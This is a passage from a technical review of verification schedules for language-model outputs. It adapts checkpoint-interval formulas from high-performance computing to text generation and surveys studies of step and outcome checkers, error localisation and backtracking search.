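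|---|---|---|
| Websites, ordinary judge | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Websites, improved judge | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Desktop software, ordinary judge | 23.4% | 24.3% |
| Desktop software, improved judge | 24.9% | 26.5% |

Earlier checks did better in all four rows, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The desktop benchmark has 369 tasks, so 1.6 points is about six tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Improving the judge added about eight points on the websites, whichever schedule it followed. The comparison doesn't fully isolate timing, because an agent that is checked every five steps usually gets more checks too.

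Formal proofs offer a cleaner test because the checker makes practically no mistakes. In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. The agent had to prove 280 statements about the correctness of software, some of it from the Linux kernel. One version submitted a single step at a time, and the other could submit a whole proof. In both versions, Rocq reported the first step that failed and what remained to be proved at that point. The agent could then keep any number of the earlier lines and rewrite the rest.

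In one example, the agent had to prove that every number in a list, up to and including position $i$, is within certain limits. It tried to apply a rule that covers only the positions before $i$, and Rocq rejected the step. The agent kept the sound opening lines of the proof and handled position $i$ as a separate case.

Afonso and colleagues compared the single-step and whole-proof versions with two models and two sets of statements. In each of the four combinations, the numbers of statements proved differed by at most three, and the whole-proof version proved more in three of them. One would expect a small difference when a checker locates the first error exactly and the agent can return to it. The versions also differed in that an agent submitting single steps sees what remains to be proved after every success, while an agent submitting a whole proof has to plan further ahead. Whether the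 agent could reason in words before each action seems to have mattered more than which version was used. Without that reasoning, it proved fewer statements and backtracked four to six times as often.

Other studies vary the timing of selection instead of repair. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a search in which one setting controls how many steps the model writes between checks. At one extreme, the checker repeatedly chooses the best partial solutions, and at the other it chooses among complete ones, which is best-of-n. The checker stays the same, but the number of checks changes with the setting. Because the model gets no feedback about its errors, the method can't show whether early feedback is better than late feedback.

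Choosing early also carries a risk that choosing among independent complete attempts avoids. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* points out that if a checker wrongly favours one line of reasoning, all the surviving attempts may end up following it. Its method therefore picks partial solutions partly at random rather than always keeping the highest-scoring ones. It beats methods that score only complete solutions and uses fewer tokens, but it changes both when and how solutions are chosen, so the gains may not come from earlier checking alone.

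None of these studies varies the timing of a check on a model's text while keeping the checker, the number of checks and the repair the same. The two that come closest, on computer-using agents and formal proofs, found small differences.

### How to test timing alone

A suitable experiment would start with complete drafts from one model. A checker would check each draft claim by claim, using only the text up to that claim, and record the first claim that fails. Every condition would then start from the same draft and the same failed claim.

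| Condition | When the model gets the note | What the model continues from |
|---|---|---|
| Early rollback | as soon as the claim fails | the text up to the failed claim, and the note |
| Late rollback | when the draft is complete | the text up to the failed claim, and the note |
| Late revision | when the draft is complete | the whole draft, and the note |
| Empty note | as soon as the claim fails | the text up to the failed claim, and a note with no finding |

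Early and late rollback should be equally accurate, because the model continues from the same words. If their accuracy differed by more than chance, something in the set-up would be wrong. They differ in the number of tokens generated and the waiting time. In the company report, the model would return to the sentence about costs in both cases, but with late rollback it would first write three more sentences that are then discarded.

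Comparing late rollback with late revision would show whether it matters that the model can see what it wrote after the mistake. In the company report, late revision leaves the false profit of €5 million where the model can see it, and the model may fail to change it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with wrong drafts suggest that this effect could be large. Many published studies compare something like early rollback with something like late revision and attribute the whole difference to timing.

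The empty note would show how much a pause achieves without any information about the error. Another condition could use late rollback but let the checker read the whole draft before it decides which claims to reject. Any improvement over ordinary late rollback would come from evidence that appears only later in the text, such as a second cost figure that contradicts the first.

All conditions need the same limit on corrections, and the number of checks must not vary along with their timing. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved fewer tasks as checks became more frequent, and it solved only 67.16% when the verifier examined every step. Researchers should also compare the conditions at equal total compute, since a model that rolls back early could use the tokens it saves on another attempt.

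The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level and with accuracy near $p$, each condition needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent answers. For a difference of two percentage points at 60% accuracy, this is about 9,400. Elimelech and colleagues had 13,500 answers per condition, although five attempts at the same problem are not independent. Once-More's three runs on the 2024 competition gave 90. Starting every condition from the same drafts should reduce the number needed, because differences between drafts would no longer add noise.

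The tasks should include both long calculations and lists of loosely related facts. If text written after a mistake makes the mistake harder to repair, late revision should do worse than late rollback on the calculations and about as well on the lists.

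## How often to check

The systems in these experiments check after every sentence, every few lines or every five actions. Frequent checks limit how much text an error can spoil, but they use computation even when nothing is wrong. Operators of large computers have faced the same trade-off since the 1970s and have formulas for the best interval. These formulas can also be used for text, although several of their assumptions don't hold for language models.

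### Saving work in a long computation

A scientific simulation may run for days on 100,000 connected computers. Even if each one fails only once a century, one of them fails about every nine hours. The software therefore saves checkpoints periodically and returns to the latest one after a failure.

Let $\mu$ be the mean time between errors, $C$ the time needed to save a checkpoint and $W$ the amount of work between two checkpoints. Saving adds $C/W$ to each unit of work. A crash announces itself at once, and on average it comes halfway through an interval, so it wastes $W/2$. The total overhead per unit of work is

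$$\frac{C}{W} + \frac{W}{2\mu}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

$$W = \sqrt{2\mu C}$$

J. W. Young published this formula in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. With a crash every 8.76 hours and checkpoints that take ten minutes, the software should save about every 100 minutes.

Silent errors need a different scheme. For example, cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the computation continues with the wrong number. Any checkpoint saved after that contains the wrong number too, so returning to it does not fix the error.

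*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses two remedies. One is to keep several old checkpoints. If there is room to keep them all, Young's interval is still the best, however long errors take to come to light, because the delay wastes the same amount of time per error whatever the interval. In one example, storage is limited to three checkpoints, and errors come to light after about 18 minutes on average. The risk of losing every good checkpoint during a ten-day run is 1 in 2,617. If saving becomes ten times faster, the best interval shrinks to less than 35 minutes, so the three checkpoints cover less time, and the risk rises to 1 in 2. Even with unlimited storage, the software could not identify the last good checkpoint.

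The other remedy is to check the state just before saving it. If the check is perfect, every checkpoint is good and the software needs to keep only one. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, derive the best interval for this scheme. Let $V$ be the cost of a check, $R$ the cost of returning to a checkpoint and $p = 1 - e^{-W/\mu}$ the chance of at least one error in an interval. The computer always does the work and runs the check. With probability $p$ it then has to go back and repeat the interval, and otherwise it saves. The expected time $E$ for one interval therefore satisfies

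$$E = W + V + p(R + E) + (1-p)C$$

and solving for $E$ gives

$$E = e^{W/\mu}(W+V) + \left(e^{W/\mu}-1\right)R + C$$

When errors are rare, the overhead per unit of work is close to $(V+C)/W + W/\mu$, which is smallest at

$$W = \sqrt{\mu(V+C)}$$

The formula for silent errors adds the time a check takes to the time a checkpoint takes, and it lacks the factor of 2 in Young's formula. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) explains the missing 2. A crash interrupts the work immediately, so it wastes half an interval on average. A silent error stays hidden until the check at the end of the interval, so it wastes the whole interval no matter when it occurred.

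### The same calculation for a text

Suppose a model writes a text of $L = 8{,}000$ tokens and makes one error per 2,000 tokens on average. A perfect check takes as much compute as generating 50 tokens. Checkpoints take no extra compute, because the prefix is itself the saved state, and discarding text takes none either. The best interval is $\sqrt{2000 \times 50}$, or about 316 tokens. Rounding to 320 divides the text into 25 equal parts. The expected compute for each part is equivalent to generating $(320+50)e^{320/2000}$, or 434 tokens, for a total of about 10,900 tokens.

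A system that checks only the finished text, and starts again after every failure, does far worse. Fewer than 2% of drafts contain no error, and the expected cost is

$$(L+V)e^{L/\mu} \approx 440{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

On these figures, early checking looks forty times as efficient. But the late system also throws away all the good text that came before the first error. Suppose instead that it checks the finished text, finds the first error, keeps everything before it and has the model write the rest again. It has to do this $L/\mu = 4$ times on average, and each time the model rewrites half the text on average. The expected cost, apart from a few hundred tokens for the checks, is

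$$L\left(1+\frac{L}{2\mu}\right) = 24{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The table adds the remaining combination, in which the system checks every 320 tokens and resumes at the first error.

| Expected cost in tokens | Return to the last passed check, or to the start | Return to the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished text only | 440,000 | 24,000 |
| Check every 320 tokens | 10,900 | 10,100 |

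Locating the error cuts the waste from late checking by a factor of 18. Checking every 320 tokens then cuts the remaining waste by slightly more than half. As with the strings of zeros, most of the apparent benefit of early checking comes from keeping good text.

Early checking also saves more when a text is likely to contain more errors. For a 2,000-token text, with one expected error, late checking that locates errors uses about 3,100 tokens, and checking every 320 tokens uses about 2,700. For an 80,000-token text, the figures are about 1.7 million and 109,000. As models make fewer errors per token, texts must be longer before early checks save much computation.

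Some checkers, such as compilers, report where an error is. If a checker can only accept or reject a prefix, it can be used in a binary search for the error, which Aupy and colleagues suggest for finding the last good checkpoint. The search tests the first half of the text, then half of whichever part must contain the error, and so on. In 8,000 tokens this takes 13 checks, which raises the late policy's total from 24,000 to about 27,000 tokens. Within a part of 320 tokens, the search would use more than 400 tokens and save 160 on average, so rewriting the whole part uses fewer tokens.

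All of these policies rewrite everything that follows an error. If the text is a list of loosely related facts, an editor could replace only the four wrong sentences. At 25 tokens per sentence, with one check before the edit and one after, the total would be about 8,200 tokens, less than any figure in the table. This would work less well for a calculation, because correcting one number could make later ones wrong.

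The exact interval has little effect on the number of tokens used. Checking every 320 tokens uses 10,900 tokens, compared with 11,400 for checking every 160 and 11,900 for checking every 640. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the error rate, a designer whose estimate of that rate is wrong by a factor of four still gets within a factor of two of the best interval, and so uses less than 10% more tokens than necessary.

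### A trial with a current model

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a version of this formula for tasks made of separate steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step and $c$ the cost of a check, measured in model calls. Checking every $k$ steps, and returning to the last passed check after a failure, costs

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}(k+c)(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

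model calls for a task of $n$ steps. The best $k$ is close to $\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$ when errors are rare and checks are cheap.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 calculation steps. At each step, it multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It made an error in 4.9% of steps, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains. The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Using a formula and earlier data, they predicted that the total number of calls would be lowest with checks every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The measured totals were lowest at those intervals. The match for 16-call checks is weak evidence, because the formula gives totals for checking every 8 and every 16 steps that are within half a percent of each other.

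A further test on 100 new chains compared this scheme with others, such as taking a vote among several attempts at each step. Checking every four steps met the reliability target with the fewest model calls. It used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as predicted, and failed once.

The trial used an unusually convenient checker, an ordinary program that combined the constants for several steps into one formula and calculated the correct result. Anyone with such a program would not need the model. The trial therefore supports the arithmetic for choosing how often to check, but it does not show that a realistic checker would do as well.

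The formula also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however much text it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that if the work is strictly proportional to the number of steps covered, checking every step is best, because waiting saves no checking work and wastes more generated steps after an error. Longer intervals help only when each check involves some fixed work. This fixed work is almost zero for a program that tests one equation, but large for a model that must reread the company's accounts before each verdict.

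### Cheap checks that miss some errors

When a full check is slow, a system can run quicker ones in between. In *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions*, Cavelan, Raina and colleagues (2015) worked out when this is worthwhile. In their scheme, a full check runs before each checkpoint and finds every error. The quick checks have recall $r$, so they miss a share $1-r$ of errors. If either kind finds an error, the computation returns to the last checkpoint.

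Consider one cheap check halfway through an interval. Half of all errors occur before it, and it catches a share $r$ of those, which each time saves half an interval of work. The average loss per error therefore falls from $W$ to $W(1-r/4)$. Let $F$ be the cost of a full check plus a checkpoint, and $V$ the cost of the cheap check. The fixed cost per interval rises from $F$ to $F+V$. When the system uses the best interval length, its overhead is proportional to the square root of the fixed cost times the share of work lost, so the cheap check pays only if

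$$(F+V)\left(1-\frac{r}{4}\right) < F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{V}{F} < \frac{r}{4-r}$$

With a recall of 0.5, the limit is one seventh of $F$. In the text example, where $F$ is 50 tokens, a check that finds half the errors is worth adding only if it takes less than about 7 tokens. With a recall of 0.8, the limit is a quarter of $F$, or 12.5 tokens.

To compare several fast checks, Cavelan and colleagues define accuracy as $r/(2-r)$ and divide it by the relative running time $V/F$. The check with the highest ratio gives the lowest overhead, apart from small rounding effects. In their example, errors occur every 8.76 hours on average, and a full check and a checkpoint together take 900 seconds.

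| Cost of the cheap check | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.5 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 30 seconds | 0.8 | 0.67 | 20.0 |
| 50 seconds | 0.9 | 0.82 | 14.7 |

The 30-second check is the best choice, although other checks are faster or more accurate. Running five 30-second checks between one full check and the next gives an expected overhead of 28.6%, compared with 33.8% for full checks alone.

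The cheap checks should not be evenly spaced. If they divide an interval into $n$ parts, the first and last parts should each take up a share

$$\frac{1}{(n-2)r+2}$$

of the interval, and each of the others $r$ times as much. Closer spacing in the middle gives a second check an early chance to catch what the one before it missed. At the end this is unnecessary, because the full check misses nothing.

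Suppose the system in the text example also has a partial check that takes one token and finds half the errors. The formulas give a full check about every 435 tokens, with nine partial checks in between. These divide the text between full checks into ten parts. The first and last are about 72 tokens long, and the eight in the middle are about 36. By the approximation for rare errors, the overhead falls from 32% to 27%. The gain is modest because the full check still has to find whatever the partial checks miss.

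A designer may have several kinds of quick check. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues proved that finding the best mixture is NP-complete, so no fast exact method is known. In their simulations, favouring the checks with the highest ratio of accuracy to running time came close to the best result. They also found that checks that raise false alarms are of limited use in such schedules.

A lightweight check can also screen each step so that the model retries a failed step immediately, instead of returning to the last checkpoint. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model errs in 5% of steps. The lightweight check takes a fifth as much compute as a model call, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. A perfect check of a whole stretch of steps takes as much compute as two calls. For a task of 1,020 steps, using perfect checks alone takes the equivalent of 1.81 calls per step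 at the best interval. Running the lightweight check twice on every step takes 1.63 and leaves up to a 5% risk of a wrong result. Running it once per step lets so few errors through that the perfect check is needed only every 51 steps. This combination takes 1.41 calls per step and leaves no errors.

### Errors that return

The checkpoint formulas assume that repeating an interval gives a fresh chance of success. This is reasonable for errors caused by cosmic radiation, which is unlikely to flip the same bit twice. It is less reasonable for a language model, which may repeat an error if it has misread the question or learned a false fact.

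Let $q$ be the chance that a retry fails in the same way. An error then takes $1/(1-q)$ retries on average instead of one, and the best interval for a text with free checkpoints becomes approximately

$$W = \sqrt{\mu(1-q)V}$$

If two in three retries fail, each error needs three retries on average. In the text example, checking at the end and resuming at the first error then uses about 56,000 tokens instead of 24,000, because the model writes the rest of the text again after each failed attempt. Checking every 320 tokens uses about 13,400 instead of 10,900, and checking every 180 lowers this to 12,900. Early checks therefore save more tokens when errors repeat, as long as some retries succeed.

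If $q$ is 1, no interval helps, and the system needs to change something before it tries again. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes agents with broken tools, where a retry returns the same broken result. The most useful response was to stop early, and a rule against loops ended such runs after 10 steps instead of 30. Where a repair was possible, locating the error helped. The paper reports that, over 120 runs, repair at the located error raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without spoiling any correct run.

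The cause of an error may also come earlier in the text than the first wrong token. Botta and colleagues took prefixes after which their bracket-completing model had gone wrong, and had it continue again from the same point. It succeeded 33% of the time. When they first deleted one token, the rate was 37%, and with two, four and eight tokens deleted it was 44%, 59% and 79%. Resuming exactly at the first error, as the 24,000-token policy does, can therefore be a mistake, because the system may also have to discard correct text, perhaps even text that has passed a check. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that a verifier alone is not enough, and that good correction depends on finding the error and choosing where to return.

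The formulas also assume that errors are equally likely everywhere. In the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the error rate varied sharply between calculations, and a model that accounted for this variation predicted failures on new chains much better than one that used a single average. Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of work still lies between the values the formula gives for the lowest and highest error rates, provided that the rates stay within those limits after every rollback. If the rates vary widely, this range is too wide to be of much use.

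Suppose all four expected errors in the 8,000-token text fall within one difficult stretch of 2,000 tokens. Checking the whole text every 320 tokens uses about 11,300 tokens. Checking only the difficult stretch, every 160 tokens, uses about 9,600. To save these tokens, the system has to identify the difficult stretch in advance.

### Fixed and adaptive placement

The simplest adjustment to a fixed interval is to delay each check until the end of a sentence, equation or block of code, where it can produce a meaningful result. Moving a check by 20 or 30 tokens makes little difference because total compute changes so little near the best interval.

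A system can also check where the model seems unsure, as Once-More does by checking the most uncertain quarter of sentences. This works only as well as uncertainty predicts errors. Chakrabarti's results suggest that uncertainty predicts the first false claim in an answer better than it predicts later ones. That may be acceptable if the system repairs the first false claim immediately, since some of the later ones may then never appear. But a model can also be confident in its first false claim, and a check that depends on uncertainty would miss it however often it ran, so a full check at the end would still be necessary.

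It also helps to check just before a step that uses a lot of compute. Suppose a model has written 100 tokens since the last check and is about to start a search that takes as much compute as generating 2,000 tokens. The search would be useless if those 100 tokens contained an error. At a rate of one error per 2,000 tokens, the chance of an error is 4.9%, so the expected waste is about 98 tokens. A 50-token check is therefore worthwhile, even though the regular one is not yet due. After only 20 tokens, the expected waste would be about 20 tokens, and the system should start the search without checking. For the same reason, it also makes sense to check before a handoff that would hide the evidence of an error.

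Rollback may not be able to undo a step that affects the outside world. Wang and colleagues note that in current checkpoint systems, an agent that returns to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. The formulas count only repeated work, so they leave out the cost of a second payment. Checks before such steps can be very fast. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies checks that run in microseconds to milliseconds on agents' shell commands and code edits. Some of them raised no false alarms, while the others were less reliable because they covered only some cases.

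When a person does the checking, each interruption takes time and attention, so fewer checks are better. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models confirmation points in a 16-step image-editing task. The best number of confirmations falls quickly once each step is right more than 80% of the time. At 99%, a single confirmation at the end is best. The square-root formula likewise gives a longer best interval between checks as errors become rarer, until the interval is as long as the task.

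### How finely to check during a search

Many systems that solve math problems use checks to choose among partial solutions, not to trigger a rollback. The model writes several continuations, a trained checker scores them, and the model extends the best one. The designer must also decide how many steps the model writes between checks.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* compared checking intervals of one to four steps. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of its three writing models, checking every third step solved about 88% of 500 competition problems. Checking every step solved 87.5% and took about four times as much computation. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best with a check after every step. Both results fit the checkpoint formula, which gives longer intervals for models that make fewer errors.

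The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within the 500 problems, harder ones needed more frequent checks. But on a separate set of still harder problems, less frequent checks tended to do better when plenty of computation was available. The paper suggests that these problems benefit from a wider search, or that the checker's scores are less reliable on them.

The same study also adapted the interval between checks to each problem's difficulty, using results from 250 other problems. With 64 candidate solutions per problem, this method solved 90.1% of problems, compared with 87.0% for checking at every step and 87.6% for choosing among complete solutions. It used about half as much computation as either. Most of the saving came from dropping weak candidates before the model extended them, which meant the model wrote less text, rather than from running fewer checks. The method relied on difficulty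 labels that came with the problems, which a system in ordinary use would have to estimate.

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) reports a similar pattern. With 32 candidates, checking each step solved 63.1% of hard problems, compared with 55.4% for checking whole solutions. On easy problems, checking whole solutions did better, solving 89.7% compared with 87.4%. The paper's text wrongly states that step checks also won on easy problems with 32 candidates. The two schedules used different checkers, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the checking interval and how much from the quality of the checker.

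The checker's quality limits what any schedule can achieve. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) starts by observing that step checkers are often trained on data, and that errors in learned systems tend to grow over long outputs. In the 2025 study of intervals, more than half of the checker's scores changed by less than 1% of their range over two steps. The study treats this as a sign that many checks are redundant, but it could also mean that the checker missed changes that mattered.

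## Checkers that miss errors or raise false alarms

The schedules for the 8,000-token text assumed a full check that finds every error and never flags correct text. Few real checkers are that accurate, and running an inaccurate one more often can make some of its faults worse.

### How small error rates add up

Let $\varphi$ be the chance that a single check flags correct text. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ checks of a correct text is

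$$1-(1-\varphi)^n$$

If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, a single check at the end wrongly flags 1% of correct texts, the 25 checks in that schedule flag 22%, and 100 checks flag 63%.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. A system that rejects the whole text after any alarm would discard 63% of correct texts if each text is checked 100 times. If the system instead goes back to the last check the text passed and rewrites 320 tokens, it would generate only about 1% more text, although each rewrite gives the model a new chance to make a mistake.

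As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a checker's alarms are false. Suppose a checker flags 80% of the 320-token passages that contain an error and 1% of those that don't. If the model makes one error per 2,000 tokens, 93% of the alarms are correct, but at one error per 200,000 tokens, only 11% are.

Repeating a check can also help, because another check may catch an error that the first missed. If a checker has a recall of 50% and its misses are independent, two checks catch 75% of errors and four catch 94%. But suppose it can never detect 40% of errors and catches five in six of the others on each attempt. Its recall on one check is still 50%, but two checks catch 58% and no number of checks can catch more than 60%. Singh and Pawar's chain of agents behaved much like this, since the second and third checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed.

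False alarms can be correlated too. A checker that misreads a correct sentence will probably reject the rewritten version as well, so the system may retry until it reaches its limit.

### A theorem against false alarms

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues studied schedules that run fast detectors between perfect checks and return to the last checkpoint after any alarm. They proved that the best such schedule uses no fast detector that raises false alarms.

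To see why, suppose one detector runs after a share $\alpha$ of the stretch between two perfect checks, and let $p = 1-\varphi$ be the chance that it stays silent when the work is correct. (The paper calls $p$ precision, a word that usually means the share of alarms that are genuine.) Even if no errors occur, the computer does this share of the work $1/p$ times on average, so the extra work per unit is

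$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

A detector placed halfway through the work with a false-alarm rate of 1% wastes about 0.5% of the work on false alarms, however rare errors are. The time it saves shrinks as errors become rarer, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the average amount of work between errors. Once errors are rare enough, false alarms therefore waste more time than the detector saves. In the proof, the work before such a detector is reduced towards zero, and the detector is then removed because it has nothing left to check.

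In the text example, suppose a 5-token check halfway between the 50-token full checks finds 80% of errors and has a 1% false-alarm rate. With one error per 2,000 tokens, the check saves about 2% of the work and its false alarms waste 0.5%, so it is worth running. It is not worth running when errors are rarer than about one per 30,000 tokens.

The theorem also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays fixed as errors become rarer. Many learned checkers output a score, so a designer can lower that rate by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the checker will then miss more errors.

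A system that writes text also doesn't have to roll back after every alarm. It could run the 50-token full check first and continue if the text passes. A false alarm then wastes 50 tokens instead of half a stretch of writing. If false alarms occur in 1% of stretches, the average waste is half a token per stretch, so the quick check remains useful however rare errors become.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the final check is perfect. A proof checker comes close, but nothing comparable exists for a company report. If the final check can miss errors, an intermediate check saves time and may also catch an error that would otherwise reach the reader. A designer might accept many false alarms to catch such errors.

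Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, call perfect detectors "more a perspective than an actual proposal", even in scientific computing. They study detectors that can miss a recent error but always find it within a known number of steps, because the error grows as the computation continues. The computer keeps at least two checkpoints and returns to the oldest after an alarm, since a later check has confirmed it. There is no such guarantee for text, because an error such as a wrong founding date in a list of facts doesn't grow, and a checker that misses it once may miss it every time.

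### Scoring steps or whole solutions

Many checkers for mathematical reasoning are reward models, so called because developers also use their scores as rewards in training. An outcome reward model gives a complete solution one score and learns from labels that show only whether the final answer is right. The checker that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 was one. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and usually learns from a label for each step.

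In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for scoring steps. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their process model estimated the chance that each step was correct, and they multiplied these estimates to score a solution. The highest-scoring of many solutions was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

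The two large models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions. Scoring steps still worked better. But all of these models ranked finished solutions, so the experiments compare what a checker learns to judge and don't test when it should run.

The advantage is less clear outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared process and outcome models across 14 subjects and found that the ordinary versions did about equally well. The most reliable checkers were outcome models that wrote out an assessment before giving a verdict, while process models that did the same performed poorly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to these process models stopping at the first mistake, which gave no credit to reasoning that later recovered, and to step labels that came from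 a language model that was sometimes wrong. Better labels might change the result.

Outcome labels can also miss errors, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts examine solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set.

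### Finding the first wrong step

A system that rolls back must locate the error first. ProcessBench tests how well checkers do this on 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the checker names exactly that step and the share of correct solutions it accepts, so a checker that accepts everything scores zero. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9, the best process reward model 56.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 87.9.

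In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report newer tests in which GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus 79.3. They also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write out its reasoning, judge each step and then judge the answer. They rewarded only the final judgement, but because checking the steps helps with judging the answer, the model improved at both. Training on 3,200 solutions raised its score from 60.3 to 85.2. Training a good step checker therefore doesn't always require human step labels.

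Checkers score much lower on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. A large process reward model that scores 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's results on individual steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones, so its low false-alarm rate was of little use.

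Rahman and colleagues found the opposite fault, false alarms, when they asked models to judge long runs by software agents. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 located the first mistake exactly in 21.9% of failed runs and to within three steps in 48.7%. An approximate location can be good enough for rollback, because a system can go back a few steps further than the checker suggests and lose only a little correct work.

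Sometimes the first step that looks wrong is not where the error began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes steps that look plausible given the earlier text but cannot support what follows. The paper proves that comparing each step only with the text before it cannot always detect the error at that step. This result follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but it means that returning to the first rejected step may leave the original mistake in place. The paper's method also tests whether each step supports the next, so it can judge a step only after the model has continued past it.

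### Searching with imperfect scores

When a system uses step scores to choose between continuations, one wrong score can make it choose a continuation that cannot lead to a correct answer. In the invoice problem, a model must choose which of three invoices, for €3,000, €5,000 and €6,000, add up to €11,000. Suppose it includes or leaves out each one with equal probability, and a checker scores each prefix as follows.

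| Decisions so far | True chance of a correct ending | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Include €3,000 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Leave out €3,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Leave out €3,000, include €5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any other two decisions | 0 | 0 |

A search that always follows the highest score includes the €3,000 invoice and can't reach €11,000. Restarting the search doesn't help, because it makes the same choice every time.

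*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes a random walk that can delete steps as well as add them. Each possible new step gets a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the score of the resulting prefix. Deleting the latest step gets a weight equal to the score of the current prefix. The system then picks a move at random according to these weights.

At the start, the weights are 0.15 for including the €3,000 invoice and 0.10 for leaving it out, so the walk wrongly includes it 60% of the time. Every continuation from there scores zero, so the walk has to go back. If it leaves out the €3,000 invoice, the weights are 0.25 for including the next one and 0.20 for going back. If it continues, it has an even chance of completing the correct selection or stepping back, provided the system can check a finished selection exactly.

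The walk reaches the answer after 16 moves on average, of which 9.5 add a decision and 6.5 delete one. Writing complete selections at random until one passes the final check would take 24 decisions on average. The walk wastes some moves because it sometimes abandons a good beginning. In this tree, choosing at random by score and restarting at dead ends would take only 4.5 decisions, but it works this well because the checker detects every dead end after the first decision.

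Much smaller errors can matter in a long text. In an example from the same paper, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Suppose the checker's scores are perfect except that they are 10% too high for any prefix ending in *a*. A search that chooses letters by these scores and never goes back will write *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 letters, this adds about two *a*'s, which is less than the usual random variation of about five. In 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, while the usual variation is about 50. Every text is still acceptable, but the search produces a very different selection of texts. For a score error of $\varepsilon$ and a text of $H$ steps, the distortion in this example grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it is nearly complete.

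Backtracking can correct this drift because the score that makes the walk enter an overrated prefix too often also makes it delete that prefix's last step too often. The paper proves that if every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final check is exact, the finished texts can come as close as desired to the right distribution. The invoice example falls outside this guarantee because no fixed factor turns a true chance of zero into 0.3. The walk still backs out of the dead end in that example.

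The number of moves grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps. That square is 64 million for 8,000 single tokens but 625 for 25 blocks, so a practical system would have to add and delete blocks larger than a single token.

The experiments used small models. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a program, backtracking reduced the error between the distribution of their lengths and the target from 92.2 to 69.8. It barely changed the share of distinct test cases, which went from 37.0% to 37.4%. Both methods had an exact final check, so these results don't show how well backtracking works when the final check is also unreliable.

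### When the writer and the checker share a blind spot

A model that checks its own text may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. Rahman and colleagues report that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether the agents had noticed by reading their written reasoning, so the figure is approximate.

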